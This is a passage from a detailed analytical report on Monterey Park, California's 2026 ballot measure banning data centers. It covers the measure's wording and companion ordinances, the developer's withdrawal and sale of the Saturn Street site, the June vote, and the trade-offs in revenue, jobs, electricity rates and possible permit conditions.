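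The one-acre threshold probably came from the 2024 zoning rules, which used it to separate data centers from smaller data processing facilities. It made sense there because the city had rules for both. A ban that used the same threshold and covered only data centers would have left out every site smaller than an acre.

Residents noticed. The City of Monterey Park's *March 4, 2026 Written Communication* (2026) includes a letter from Bryant Phan, a District 3 resident who works for a utility, who wrote that acreage should not be a factor. At least three other people sent copies of a shared letter (one of them forgot to replace "[Name]" at the bottom). It made four requests:

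- Pass a citywide ordinance immediately.
- Do not rush an incomplete measure to make the June election.
- Change specific sections of the municipal code in the measure itself, instead of telling the council to act "promptly" later.
- Close the one-acre loophole.

The council agreed to work on an ordinance. Before voting, it removed the one-acre limit but kept the June date and the word "promptly".

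On March 5, Douglas Carstens, a lawyer at Carstens, Black & Minteer, wrote to suggest more changes. Berger (2026) replied on March 6, in *Response to March 5, 2026 Correspondence Regarding Citywide Data Center Prohibition*, that the council could not reconsider the wording it had approved "on Wednesday (or Thursday morning)" because the deadline was that day. He invited Carstens to comment on the ordinances in April instead.

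A November election would have left months for this kind of editing, but it would also have given the developer more time to campaign against the ban.

### The final text

The measure has nine sections:

1. **The ban.** It adds a prohibition on data centers to the land-use element, for every land-use category in the city, and defines the term.
2. **Zoning and rival measures.** The council must promptly adopt zoning rules to carry out the ban. If voters also approve a competing measure on the same ballot, both take effect except where they directly conflict, and there the one with more votes wins. The City of Monterey Park's *Notice of Election* (2026) listed no competing measure.
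3. **Interpretation.** Courts and officials must read the measure in a way that fits state and federal law. If a court strikes down one part, the rest survives.
4. **Conflicting rules.** The measure overrides them, including rules that voters approved earlier.
5. **Broad reading.** The city must interpret the measure broadly, in line with its purpose.
6. **Past violations.** The city can still punish violations of the old rules that took place before the measure took effect.
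7. **The old rules.** If a court strikes down the entire measure, any rules that it repealed or changed come back.
8. **Repairs.** The council should try to fix and readopt any part that a court strikes down, so as "to allow imposition of the tax."
9. **Effective date.** The measure takes effect ten days after the council certifies the election results.

The measure contains no tax, so the phrase in Section 8 must be left over from an older tax measure, which shows how quickly someone put the text together. The phrase is harmless because no court would find a tax in a ban on data centers.

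The ballot question described the ban as "continuing until ended by voters". The measure's text does not say how long the ban lasts, but section 9217 keeps it in force until voters end it. The City of Monterey Park's March press release incorrectly said that the measure would amend the municipal code. The measure amends the general plan and leaves the code to the council.

More importantly, the final text has no exemption for ordinary server rooms. The draft exempted small facilities incidental to another use, but the council removed that exemption along with the one-acre limit. Staff returned to the problem in April.

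### The April ordinances

By April 20 the developer had withdrawn its application, but residents worried that it could reapply or that another company could take its place. The council voted for three nearly identical ordinances that night.

The first was an urgency ordinance, which took effect immediately. The second, Ordinance 2278, was a regular version of the same ban. It needed another vote, and the council approved it on May 6 in a batch of routine items (*City Council Meeting, May 6, 2026*, 2026). Regular ordinances normally take effect after 30 days, in this case on June 5. The regular version would protect the city if a court decided there had been no real emergency.

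On May 6, the council also approved Ordinance 2279, which made the zoning changes that Measure NDC called for and was timed to take effect on the same day as the measure. Hou said that passing it in advance would avoid more notices and hearings after the election. It also resolved the residents' complaint about the word "promptly", since there would be no gap between the vote and the new zoning.

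The overlapping laws protected against different problems. If a court struck down Measure NDC, Ordinance 2279 would probably become invalid too, and Section 7 of the measure would restore any rules the measure had replaced. Data centers would still be illegal under Ordinance 2278, which did not depend on the election. If a later council repealed Ordinance 2278, Measure NDC would still ban data centers.

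The ordinances removed data centers from the permitted uses in Saturn Park and the Marketplace. In Saturn Park, they also removed data processing facilities, which are smaller, and repealed the rules for development agreements. Carrie, the District 5 lawyer, had found that another office zone still listed data processing facilities as a permitted use. Hou thought the new ordinances made that listing irrelevant, but he recommended deleting it anyway, and the council agreed.

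Members of the Laborers' International Union spoke against the ordinances. Ralph Velador argued that the city already had a process for rejecting bad projects and did not need to outlaw them in advance. "You can kill a project at any moment," he said, according to *MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026*.

He was right about large data centers, which needed a development agreement from the council. But before the moratorium, staff had to approve a small data processing facility in Saturn Park if it met the written standards. Deciding case by case would also have left new proposals to whoever was on the council at the time, and by then many residents did not trust the council to reject them.

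#### The nuisance declaration

All three ordinances declare data centers a public nuisance. When a city goes to court over a nuisance, it usually has to prove that the activity causes harm. If a city law already declares the activity a nuisance, the city generally only has to prove that the activity is taking place. A judge can then order the owner to stop.

At the hearing, Hrag Balian, a founder of No Data Center Monterey Park, compared data centers to a car that cannot go slower than 80 miles an hour, which a city with a speed limit of 40 would have to ban. The comparison does not fit the Saturn Street project very well, because the city's consultants had predicted that the project's equipment would meet the noise limit, although with no margin at night.

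The council was free to give more weight to residents' concerns than to its consultants, and it can declare something a nuisance without studying any particular building. The declaration is therefore weak evidence of how harmful this data center would have been. It would also have helped the city little against the developer's claim of an unconstitutional taking, because courts judge such claims by long-established nuisance law, and the city declared this nuisance in the middle of a dispute.

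#### The retroactive date

The ordinances apply retroactively to June 21, 2023. Hou did not explain the date at the hearing, but it is probably when the council adopted the Marketplace plan, which first allowed data centers as the main use of a property. The plan dates from 2023, and June 21 was the third Wednesday of the month, one of the council's two regular meeting days.

The retroactive date matters most for businesses that are already open. When a city changes its zoning, it usually lets existing lawful businesses continue. A data center that had opened since June 2023 could lose that protection, because under the ordinances it would have been illegal from the start. The city does not seem to have one, and HMC StratCap had no permit to lose, so the date was mostly a precaution. Measure NDC has no retroactive date.

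### What counts as a data center?

Under Measure NDC, a data center can be a building, a group of structures or a dedicated space inside a building. It must house "a large group of networked computer systems" that store and process data "for off-site and on-site users", and its purpose must be the remote storage, processing or distribution of large amounts of data. The measure does not define "large". It lists generators and cooling equipment as things a data center may have, so a building without them could still qualify.

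The April ordinances add an exception for an "associated data room or server room", meaning an enclosed space with servers that are incidental to the property's main use and serve only that use. Hou said the exception would protect offices, institutions and other ordinary businesses, but not anyone who processes data commercially for others.

Some cases are harder than others.

A hospital's server room is a dedicated space with off-site users, since doctors and patients look up records from home. The measure alone would ban it if the hospital's computers count as a "large group". The exception in the ordinances should cover it, as long as the servers support only that hospital. If they also held records for clinics elsewhere, the city would have to decide whether they still served only the property they were on.

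A university computing cluster fits the measure's definition more closely, because it is a large group of networked computers that researchers often use remotely. The exception would probably cover a cluster that served one campus, but probably not if the university rented time on the machines to companies. A state university might not need the exception, because cities generally cannot enforce their zoning against the state.

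The exception would not help a telephone exchange, since the equipment is the main use of the building. The phone company would have to argue that an exchange is not a data center. It would have a good case, because an exchange mostly passes data along and stores little of it. Federal law also stops cities from effectively prohibiting telephone service, and Section 3 requires the city to read the measure in line with federal law.

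The ordinances clearly ban a 5,000-square-foot building where a company rents out server space to local businesses, because the site processes data for others. The council removed the one-acre limit to cover sites like this. Under the measure alone, the owner could still argue that a few dozen servers are not a "large group".

The owner might also argue that the word "and" in "off-site and on-site users" means a data center must serve both kinds. A building whose customers all connect from elsewhere has no on-site users, so this reading would exempt many of the largest data centers in the world. A court would almost certainly reject the argument, because the measure requires a broad reading and its definition refers to remote storage.

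The exception for server rooms would be invalid if a hospital's server room counted as a data center under Measure NDC. The council cannot amend the land-use element, so it cannot use an ordinance to permit something the voters have banned.

The city can answer that it was only clarifying what voters meant. Courts usually accept a city's interpretation of its own general plan if it is reasonable, and it is hard to imagine voters wanting to close a hospital's server room, so the hospital is probably safe. But on March 4 the council could have avoided the question by deleting only the words about acreage and keeping the exemption for incidental facilities.

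### Was the ballot question slanted?

The ballot question was whether to ban data centers citywide "to protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health" and to "prevent impacts to electricity and water rates". It included only reasons to vote yes. California law requires a city's ballot question to be impartial and not argumentative.

A city can lose in court for listing benefits in a ballot question. In 2024, opponents of a proposed tax in Richmond, California, objected to a list in the ballot question that included clean air, parks and emergency response, and the judge ruled for them, according to *N24 1181 Minutes* (2024). Monterey Park's question also told voters what they would gain, but it gave the purposes of the ban, while Richmond's listed services that the tax might pay for.

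Some of Monterey Park's reasons were also better than others:

- Air quality was a fair concern, given the diesel generators and the city's failure to estimate their exhaust.
- The claim about drinking water was weak. The city's study showed that the Saturn Street project would have used less than half of 1 percent of the city's supply.
- The claim about electricity rates was the least accurate. Southern California Edison serves much of the region, and the state regulates its rates. A data center in a neighboring city could affect bills in Monterey Park just as much as one on Saturn Street, so a local ban could not prevent the effect.

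A lawsuit over the last two claims would have had a reasonable chance of succeeding. But challengers have to show with clear and convincing proof that the wording is false or misleading, and sue before the ballots are printed. There were no reports that anyone sued.

The city had written questions this way before. The City of Monterey Park's *Notice of Measure* (2022) includes a sales tax question that begins with a long list of benefits, including "protecting local drinking water", and also uses the phrase "until ended by voters". These similarities and the stray reference to a tax in Section 8 suggest that the city based Measure NDC on one of its tax measures. The slant was probably more a habit than a plan for this election, but the question was still one-sided.

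Crystal Lee, who went door to door for the measure, told the council in April that voters found its wording confusing. Residents had seen "No Data Center" signs for months, and now they had to vote yes to keep data centers out. Another volunteer said he had spent part of that week replacing the old signs with "Yes on NDC" signs.

The council members also campaigned openly for the measure. Yang, Lo and Sanchez were among those who signed *MPK Argument in Support*, the official argument for a yes vote, which warned that "once we allow data centers, it is very hard to remove them". This was legal, since ballot arguments are supposed to take sides. The argument was also the proper place for the reasons given in the ballot question, and the city could have left them out of the question itself.

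## Why did the developer withdraw, and how did the city vote?

HMC StratCap withdrew its application on March 31, 2026. The company blamed the city's new restrictions and the coming vote, which the council had approved under pressure from residents. Its Australian parent also had a better use for its money in Sydney, which probably made the decision easier. On June 2, with no organized opposition left, about 88 percent of voters approved Measure NDC.

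### The last attempts to save the project

The developer scheduled community meetings for Saturday, February 28, at a clubhouse in Barnes Park, where opponents had held their teach-in seven weeks earlier. Almost three months had passed since Marsh promised such meetings, and the council was four days away from voting on the ballot measure. The city said in a statement that it was not sponsoring the meetings and had not helped plan them, and it referred questions to the company.

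Meetings like these might have helped in November. The company could have corrected the false claims about water before they spread, and residents would have had less reason to feel that the project had been hidden from them. By late February, many of them had told the council that no study would change their minds.

Christopher reported in the Los Angeles Times article *'You're a liar'* that the crowd booed Marsh on his way to the podium at the March 4 hearing. He told the council that his company had invested tens of millions of dollars and become the city's largest landowner. When he said there had been "no widespread opposition" until late 2025, people yelled that he was a liar. Marsh was right about the timing, but that did little for his case because few residents had heard of the project before then.

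Marsh also asked to discuss other uses for the land and warned that a June election would make cooperation harder. The offer gave the council little reason to wait, because the council could discuss other uses with the owner whether or not it banned data centers, and the deadline for the June ballot was two days away.

Visible support for the project had also shrunk. About a third of the speakers on February 4 had favored the project or opposed a ban. In March, Christopher saw more than 200 people in the room, and the only supporters were a few company representatives and some union members in orange vests. The hearing lasted seven hours. Organizers had set up a mahjong parlor and a lion dance to draw the city's Chinese residents to the meetings.

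### The withdrawal letter

The developer's parent company in Australia cited the new restrictions on data centers and the June vote in its March 31 letter, which the city posted on its website. "These regulations are not conducive for data center development," the company wrote, according to Christopher.

Huang reported in *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash* that the company notified the city of its withdrawal that Tuesday and said it would not contest the ballot measure. The company also wanted to work with the city on "productive land uses" that the community would support.

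Some accounts give a later date. Bisnow's *SoCal City Decisively Passes First-In-Nation Data Center Ban* put the withdrawal in April, citing the San Gabriel Valley Tribune. The confusion may have arisen because the news spread in the first days of April and the company did not tell the Australian stock exchange until April 7, the first trading day after Easter. The company sent its letter almost three weeks before the council passed its own ban on April 20, so that vote could not have caused the withdrawal. The company did know, however, that staff were drafting the ban.

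The developer's promise not to contest the measure probably did not rule out a later lawsuit. A Los Angeles Times report, republished by Governing as *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*, described it as a promise to stay out of the ballot fight. There were no reports that the company sued.

Staying out of the campaign also made business sense. The company still owned 33 acres in Monterey Park, and it or a buyer would need the council's cooperation to build anything else there. Campaigning against the measure would have cost money and damaged goodwill, and winning would not have changed the council's mind.

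### What the company told investors

DigiCo, the trust that held the land, is listed on the Australian stock exchange, so it has to keep its investors informed. Its announcements show that its plans changed quickly.

On November 12, 2025, DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's chief executive, Chris Maher, said that 1977 Saturn Street, which the company called LAX1, was "on track for approval" by the end of December (*Chair and CEO 2025 AGM Addresses*, 2025). The company expected to start demolition in early 2026 and construction in the second half of that year, and to open the data center in 2028. Two days later, Pugh asked the city to postpone the hearing.

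Maher also described a second data center, LAX2, that the company was planning for the neighboring property. The two would have a combined capacity of 66 MW. The plans for 1977 Saturn Street set aside 36 MW for computers, so the second building would have had about 30 MW. Even after the withdrawal, Christopher could describe the company's plans for the neighboring land only as "an undisclosed development". In January, Sanchez had warned that one data center would lead to others across the San Gabriel Valley.

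The speech also makes the opponents' word "hyperscale" easier to defend, because the company's pitch to investors was closer to the residents' petition than to the city's 2024 study. In that study, the city's consultants wrote about private clients moving their existing servers into the building. Maher told investors that several American hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, had shown strong interest in both sites. The speech doesn't indicate that any of them had signed a lease, however, and such companies also rent space in medium-sized buildings.

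By February the company had shifted its focus to Sydney. DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's *DigiCo Delivers Strong 1H FY26 Result and Accelerates SYD1 Expansion* (2026), published 16 days after the council's February 4 meeting, does not mention Los Angeles. The company planned to spend its available money mainly on an 88 MW expansion in Sydney that already had approvals and a power supply. It expected the project to earn 15 percent a year on its construction cost. It also planned to look for chances to move money out of its American properties.

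DigiCo Infrastructure REIT told investors in an April 7 notice that it had withdrawn after the council advised that approval was "uncertain". That word understated the opposition of the council, which had unanimously put a ban on the ballot. The letter to the city a week earlier had been more candid.

The notice contains another sign that the company had given up on both Monterey Park buildings, although it had applied to build only one. Each of the company's announcements ends with its total planned computing capacity across all sites. That total fell from 238 MW in February to 172 MW on April 7, a drop of 66 MW, which is exactly the combined capacity of the two buildings.

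Maher said in April that the company would work with the city to find another use for the land, but a month later it decided to sell. DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's *Sale of CHI1 and Strengthened Balance Sheet* (2026), dated May 6, announced that the company was looking for ways to turn both Monterey Park sites into cash and had agreed to sell a data center in Chicago for US$750 million. The company expected the Chicago sale to cut its gearing, a measure of debt relative to assets, from 36 to 17 percent.

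### Did the residents stop it?

Roxana Farahani, a co-founder of No Data Center Monterey Park, said the withdrawal showed that neighbors could "win against big corporations", according to Colorado Boulevard's *Data Center Developer Withdraws Monterey Park Proposal* (2026). *In Massive Victory, Community Stops Monterey Park Data Center* (2026), from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, also credited the community, though it wrongly called the project "water intensive". In the trade press, CoStar News' *US data center backlash takes shape in Los Angeles* (2026) described the withdrawal as local resistance overcoming growing demand.

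The company's finances suggest a second explanation. Morningstar's *ASX data center player sells US assets to bolster balance sheet* reported that investors were increasingly worried about DigiCo's balance sheet. DigiCo's securities rose more than 20 percent during trading on May 6, after it announced the Chicago sale and its plan to sell the Los Angeles sites. It had also been under pressure for months because its securities traded below the value of its assets. Its leadership was unsettled as well. Michael Juniper was chief executive in February, but by April Maher was back in the job on an interim basis.

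These pressures were real, but they don't explain why the project ended. In November DigiCo was seeking customers for the Los Angeles sites and a partner to buy up to half of LAX1. If the council had approved the building that month, DigiCo might still have sold it in 2026, as it sold the one in Chicago. But the buyer would have had permission for a data center, and Monterey Park would probably have ended up with one.

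The company's finances better explain why it withdrew without a fight. It faced a moratorium until January 2027, an unfinished EIR, an election and possibly a lawsuit, and spending money on them would have left less for Sydney. Residents had taken away the prospect of approval, and the company had little to lose by leaving because it had other options. A richer developer, or one with nowhere better to build, might have held on longer.

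### The campaign for Measure NDC

After the developer withdrew, the organizers had to keep people interested in banning data centers even though nobody was trying to build one in the city anymore. Je-Show Yang, whose article on the project's electricity use had appeared before the December hearing, managed the Yes on Measure NDC campaign. She told Colorado Boulevard that voters "still need to show up" and that the council still had to pass its own ordinance.

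Judy Chu, the local member of Congress and a former mayor of Monterey Park, endorsed the campaign, as did State Senator Sasha Renée Pérez. Three council members signed the official ballot argument in favor, and volunteers went door to door.

The measure had no formal opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times report in Governing. HMC StratCap had sent out flyers and run Facebook ads over the winter, but it promised to stay out of the election. The building trades had argued against a ban in February, and the laborers' union spoke against the council's ordinances as late as April 20. No union seems to have campaigned against the measure, probably because there was no longer a project to employ its members.

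After the vote, Khara Boender, state policy director of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, said the result "sends a signal that the area is closed for business". If the coalition was worried about a precedent, it had little to gain from spending money in Monterey Park, because it would probably have lost anyway and drawn more attention to the measure.

News reports gave no figures for campaign spending. California requires committees that raise or spend at least $2,000 in a year to file reports, so the city clerk should have the Yes campaign's reports if it reached that amount. The largest known sum was the $210,000 in public money that the council had set aside to hold the election.

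In February, Carrie and other residents feared that the developer's money would decide a ballot campaign, but the developer withdrew, so this fear was never tested.

### The result

Los Angeles County released the first results on the night of June 2. Just before midnight, nearly 86 percent of more than 7,000 votes favored the measure, according to CBS News' *Monterey Park data center ban gets strong support in early returns*. The lead grew over the following week. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reported the count as of June 10.

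| | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early count | 6,602 | 1,041 | 86.38% |
| Ballots added by June 10 | 3,719 | 321 | 92.05% |
| Total on June 10 | 10,321 | 1,362 | 88.34% |

Ballots counted later favored the measure even more. In California, the first results come mostly from mail ballots returned well before election day, and those voters tend to be older and more conservative. The increase in support probably reflects who votes late rather than a change of opinion late in the campaign.

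Steven Kung called the result a "victory landslide" in an interview for *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC, banning power-hungry data centers* (Hayes, 2026). Mayor Yang used the same word on Facebook.

News coverage mostly ended with the June 10 count, and no reports gave a certified total or the date the measure took effect. California counties have about a month to certify an election. The measure was to take effect ten days after the council certified the result, so it probably took effect in July. The exact date made little practical difference because the council's own ban had been in force since April.

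The reports did not include turnout. The 11,683 votes counted by June 10 equal about one for every five residents. Turnout among registered voters was higher, since the population includes children and noncitizens. The election coincided with California's statewide primary, so many people would have voted that day even without Measure NDC.

### How much does the margin prove?

A margin this large is good evidence that most voters did not want data centers in their city. To defeat the measure with the same turnout, a No campaign would have had to win over about 4,500 yes voters, or 43 percent of them. Well-funded opponents often reduce support for a ballot measure, but rarely by that much.

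Opposition to data centers also extended well beyond the streets around Saturn Park, despite Carrie's worry about voters who live farther away. The city has five council districts, and the site is in District 5. Even if that district cast a fifth of the votes and all of them were yes, the rest of the city must have voted about 85 percent yes.

The crowds at City Hall had therefore reflected public opinion fairly well, though if anything they made the city look more divided than it was. About a third of the February speakers had taken the other side, compared with 12 percent of voters in June. Some of those speakers were union members who lived elsewhere and could not vote in Monterey Park.

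The margin is much weaker evidence of how people would have voted on the actual project. By June, nobody was offering the city $5 million a year in taxes or the construction jobs, so a yes vote had no obvious downside. The environmental impact report that might have addressed some of the objections did not exist. The ballot question listed only benefits of the ban, and no funded campaign told voters what they might lose. People who would have accepted a smaller data center, or one with cleaner generators, had no way to say so on the ballot.

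If HMC StratCap had kept pursuing the project and spent heavily on the campaign, the measure would probably have passed by a smaller margin, and more people on both sides might have voted. The company withdrew before the campaign began, which suggests that it thought it was unlikely to win.

### The site since the vote

Ten days after the election, DigiCo found a buyer for both properties. DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's *DigiCo Enters Into a Conditional Agreement to Sell LAX1 and LAX2 Sites* (2026) gives a price close to what the company had paid but does not name the buyer. DigiCo expected to complete the sale between July and December 2026.

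In August the sale was still pending. The Motley Fool Australia's *DigiCo Infrastructure REIT posts FY26 earnings beat, outlines expansion plans* (2026) reported that the company expected about A$470 million in net proceeds from Chicago and Los Angeles together. In May it had expected about A$360 million from Chicago, which leaves around A$110 million for the Monterey Park land, or US$78 million at the exchange rate the company was using. That is close to the US$72.5 million the two sites had cost.

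By early December there were no reports that the sale had closed. DigiCo was the last confirmed owner of 1977 Saturn Street, and nobody had publicly proposed anything new for the site.

The buyer agreed to pay about US$2.2 million an acre after voters had banned data centers, so it presumably has some other profitable use in mind. Housing is a reasonable guess, since Wong had thought that little else would make money in Saturn Park. But the sale was conditional, and the buyer could still have backed out.

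Housing plans have already returned to the street, on a different property. The Real Deal's *Olson eyes 159 townhomes in Monterey Park* (2026) reported that the homebuilder Olson Urban Housing wanted to replace two vacant medical office buildings at 2100 Saturn Street and 601 Potrero Grande Drive with a gated community on the eight-acre site. Olson asked for a density bonus, which under state law lets a developer build more homes than the zoning allows if some of them are affordable. It offered to reserve eight of the townhomes for households with very low incomes.

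The city decided that the townhouses did not need a CEQA study and filed a notice of that decision on June 22. The state's CEQAnet database lists it as *159 unit condo development, 8 live/work units, 8 very low income units* (2026). Cities normally file these notices after they approve a project, so Olson may already have had its approval when The Real Deal described the plans three days later.

The 159 homes would meet about 3 percent of the city's state target of roughly 5,200. At the same density, DigiCo's 33 acres could hold about 650 homes, an eighth of the target. Building that many could lead the city to reconsider the question it dropped from the ballot in March. Berger had warned that allowing much more housing in Saturn Park without a public vote could invite a legal challenge. A buyer who wanted to fill the site with homes might be able to use a density bonus, as Olson did, or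 might need the council to ask the voters again.

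## What did the city give up, and could stricter conditions have met the objections?

Monterey Park gave up an estimated $5 million a year in revenue, more than 200 temporary construction jobs and a small public park. The revenue would have mattered to a city of its size, though the public could not check the estimate. Stricter conditions could have removed most of the diesel exhaust and guaranteed the city some of the money, but they would not have satisfied residents who objected to any large industrial building beside their homes.

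### The revenue estimate

News reports usually attributed the $5 million to the developer, as De Anda did, but city staff used the number too. Je-Show Yang wrote that the staff report projected $6.5 million during construction and $5 million in recurring revenue, so it would be wrong to combine the two into a range of $5 million to $6.5 million a year. Yang complained that staff gave no breakdown, and it is unclear whether they calculated the $5 million themselves or took it from the developer.

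Property tax would probably have covered only part of it. California's basic rate is 1 percent of assessed value, and cities often keep between a tenth and a fifth of the revenue. At those shares, the building and its servers would have to be worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion to bring the city $5 million a year. A data center with 36 MW for computers might cost $400 million to $500 million to build, and the tenants' servers could cost the same amount again. The city would then receive roughly $1 million to $2 million a year.

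The rest would have had to come from other sources, such as a tax on utility bills, which many California cities charge. SCDF's *Big Beautiful Boxes*, an industry outlook for 2025, puts Southern California's electricity rates at around 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the data center's power would have cost about $50 million to $60 million a year, so each percentage point of tax would have raised at least half a million dollars. The company could also have promised fixed payments in its development agreement.

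Fixed payments would have been safer for the city than tax revenue, which depends on how full a data center is. In a letter to the council, Bianca Li warned that demand for the computing power might not last five years. A guaranteed minimum payment would have moved some of that risk to the company.

A California city of 60,000 with its own police and fire departments might have a general fund of $50 million to $80 million a year for everyday services. On that estimate, $5 million would have been roughly 6 to 10 percent of the city's main budget, or about $83 per resident. Alice Li, another resident who wrote to the council, called the benefits "minuscule", which seems too dismissive. According to Christopher, the company said the money could support park maintenance, libraries and repairs without higher taxes on residents.

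Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, earns more from the industry because it owns its electric utility and has dozens of data centers. The utility pays about $33 million a year into the city's general fund, and about $16 million of that comes from data centers, according to the City of Santa Clara. Monterey Park would have had one data center, and Southern California Edison would have collected the electricity payments.

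### Jobs

The developer's figure of more than 200 construction jobs, which LAist reported, covered about two years of work. After that, the City of Monterey Park expected up to 26 people a day to work in the building, including the evening and night shifts. Filling those shifts seven days a week would take about 36 full-time employees. Clients' technicians and the crews who deliver and remove equipment would add occasional work.

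That is very few people for a site of 15.8 acres. City rules called for 848 parking spaces, and the developer planned 68.

The unions cared mainly about the construction jobs. All construction jobs are temporary, and two years is long for one project, but opponents often dismissed these jobs as temporary. David Moore of the Laborers' International Union told the council in April that rejecting data centers "sends those jobs and investments somewhere else", according to *MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026*. Dave Jones, the longtime resident, answered that other development in Monterey Park would provide more jobs for longer. He could be right if someone builds hundreds of homes on the company's land, but so far nobody has proposed any there.

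### The business park and the public park

In his February letter, which the city published, Pugh offered the project as a way to fix "the chronic vacancy plaguing Saturn Park". The project would have replaced one large empty building, but it probably would have done little for the empty offices nearby, since a few dozen workers do not support many shops or restaurants. It could also have made the neighboring land less attractive for housing, which Wong saw as the main alternative.

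The land has kept its value without a data center, since DigiCo found a buyer at about the price it had paid. The city has therefore probably only delayed the site's revival.

New housing, however, would bring the city less money. If 650 homes on DigiCo's 33 acres were worth $900,000 each, the city's share of the property tax would be about $600,000 to $1.2 million a year. The new residents would also need police, libraries and other services, while a data center needs few. But the city would get homes that the state requires it to plan for.

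The public park was a minor part of the offer. Je-Show Yang described it as a pocket park, accompanied by a $200,000 deposit toward extending a trail. The deposit equals about two weeks of the projected revenue. She also wanted the city to require maintenance money, and doubted that many families would spend time next to 24 diesel generators.

### Would residents' electricity bills have risen?

The data center probably would not have raised other customers' electric bills noticeably. Brittany Gleiter, a resident whose letter is in the same file, asked the council why people should "double or triple" their current rates for no clear benefit. One building could not have raised rates that much. Edison has about five million customer accounts, so if the data center had left $10 million a year in costs for others to pay, the average account would have paid about $2 more a year.

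The developer planned to build and own the substation on its site and promised "no pass-through costs" to residents, according to Streetsblog LA. The City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center Project*, a consultants' appendix on off-site work, reported that Edison could supply the project from two nearby substations, Mesa and Newmark. Edison would have needed new relays at both, a 66-kilovolt line, and seven or eight steel poles. Utilities commonly make large customers pay for their connections in advance and sometimes refund part of the money as the customers' bills bring in revenue.

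Edison had recently upgraded Mesa to roughly double its capacity, according to Bisnow. Edison's customers were already paying for that upgrade, so a large new customer would have helped cover the cost.

The effect on rates is harder to predict. Customers who need more than 500 kilowatts pay Edison for the energy they use, at prices that vary by time of day, and for their highest demand. The state utilities commission decides how much Edison may collect in total and how to divide it among types of customers. Other customers have less to cover if a data center pays more than it costs to serve, but they pay the difference if Edison has to buy expensive power or build new lines for it and the data center does not pay the full cost. The developer could promise to pay for a substation, but it could not control how the commission set rates.

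Recent research is mixed on whether growing electricity demand raises prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew fastest, where utilities could spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. But in PJM, the grid that serves much of the country from New Jersey to Illinois, the independent market monitor calculated that data centers had added about $9 billion to the cost of securing one year's supply of power capacity. *SB 978 (Pérez)*, a staff analysis for the California Senate's energy committee, also notes rising transmission costs in PJM.

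These findings are compatible because new customers lower everyone's costs when the grid has room for them and raise costs when it does not. The substations near Saturn Street had room, but that is only weak evidence that the region had enough power plants.

Santa Clara has had the same argument. Nico Procos, head of its electric utility, told state legislators that developers pay directly for their substations and that data centers put "downward pressure" on rates. The Silicon Valley Voice, a local newspaper, pointed out that Santa Clara raised rates by 8 percent in January 2023 and 5 percent that July, after years of 3 percent increases. All customers got the same increases, even though one group used four times as much electricity as all the others combined. The utility blamed gas prices and construction costs, so the increases do not prove that data centers were responsible, but they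 show that residents can face steep increases even in a city full of data centers.

### Home values

Felicia Sandoval, a teacher who lives in District 3, told the council in April that people "can't even sell their homes" once a data center opens nearby. She cited videos she had seen, and no speaker that night gave figures on home sales. FAS's *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, tracks the taxable value of data center property in six places, not the prices of neighboring houses.

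The closest homes, whose owners would have lived with the noise and the view, would probably have lost some value, and homes across most of the city little or none. Bianca Li argued that the total loss would be larger than the tax revenue. If 200 homes worth $900,000 each lost 5 percent of their value, the loss would be $9 million, or a little less than two years of the projected revenue. On those assumptions, the city as a whole would have gained more than it lost, but the owners of those 200 homes would have borne the loss for a benefit that everyone shared. The council could have asked the developer to compensate them, but nobody seems to have proposed this.

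### Conditions the council could have set

The council could have asked for a lot in return for signing a development agreement, because it could refuse to sign one. It also had examples to copy in FAS's review of 42 local ordinances on data centers and ten community benefits agreements, which are contracts that specify what a developer will give the community.

The table is a rough judgment of how well the main alternatives would have answered four common objections.

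| Alternative | Diesel exhaust | Noise | Electricity bills | Closeness to homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIR with binding conditions | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Cleanest diesel generators | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Batteries instead of diesel | Yes | Slightly | No | No |
| 10 MW size limit | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| 500-foot distance from homes | Partly | Mostly | No | Yes |
| State laws of 2026 | No | No | Partly | No |

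For an environmental impact report (EIR), the consultants would have had to analyze the generator exhaust, the main gap in the 2024 study, and compare the project with alternatives. If they found significant effects, the council would have had to condition any approval on all feasible measures to reduce them. It could still have approved the project if significant effects remained, but only by explaining in writing why the benefits outweighed them.

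Residents could then have forced a vote on the development agreement. Berger explained on February 4 that the council would have to adopt the agreement by ordinance, which would take effect after 30 days. Opponents could petition for a referendum in that time, and the agreement "could be defeated at the ballot box" (City Council Transcripts, *City Council Meeting Feb 4 2026*, 2026). He said he had seen this happen in other cities.

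A referendum would have been a better test of opinion than Measure NDC, because people would have voted on a specific building with known conditions and payments. But it would have been much harder for the opponents, who would have had 30 days to collect signatures from 10 percent of registered voters. The developer would also still have had a strong incentive to spend money on the campaign.

Cleaner backup power would have been the easiest condition to set, because the council could have required the cleanest class of diesel generators by name.

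Batteries would have eliminated on-site exhaust, but the project would have needed far more of them than the 2024 plans included. Matching a full day of diesel would have taken about 1,200 megawatt-hours of batteries, as much as a large grid storage plant holds. Four hours of backup would have taken about 200 megawatt-hours, which is more realistic, but tenants would have had to accept that their servers would shut down in a longer blackout.

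**Size and distance limits** address the neighbors' objections most directly, but on this site a strict limit is hard to tell apart from a ban. The property has the same area as a square about 830 feet wide, and the nearest homes are 65 feet from its western edge. A rule that kept data centers 500 feet from homes would have ruled out roughly the western half of the property, plus part of the northeast.

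A size limit would have left more room for compromise. "Not every data center is a behemoth project," Ralph Velador of the laborers' union told the council in April. A 10 MW building would have needed three generators to run it instead of 12. But if revenue shrank in proportion, the city would have received about $1 million a year, and a company that had paid $39 million for the property might not have thought the project worthwhile.

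All of these conditions would also have been much harder to enforce than a ban, because somebody would have had to check the generators, measure the noise and penalize violations for decades. By February, many residents trusted neither the council nor the company to do this.

### SB 978 and the other state bills

Lo wanted the state to act because he expected a "patchwork" otherwise, with data centers in some cities and not in others. He backed SB 978, which the Office of Senator Sasha Renée Pérez announced in *Senator Pérez introduces legislation to protect communities*. The press release named Monterey Park as a place where the growth of data centers had caused strong concern.

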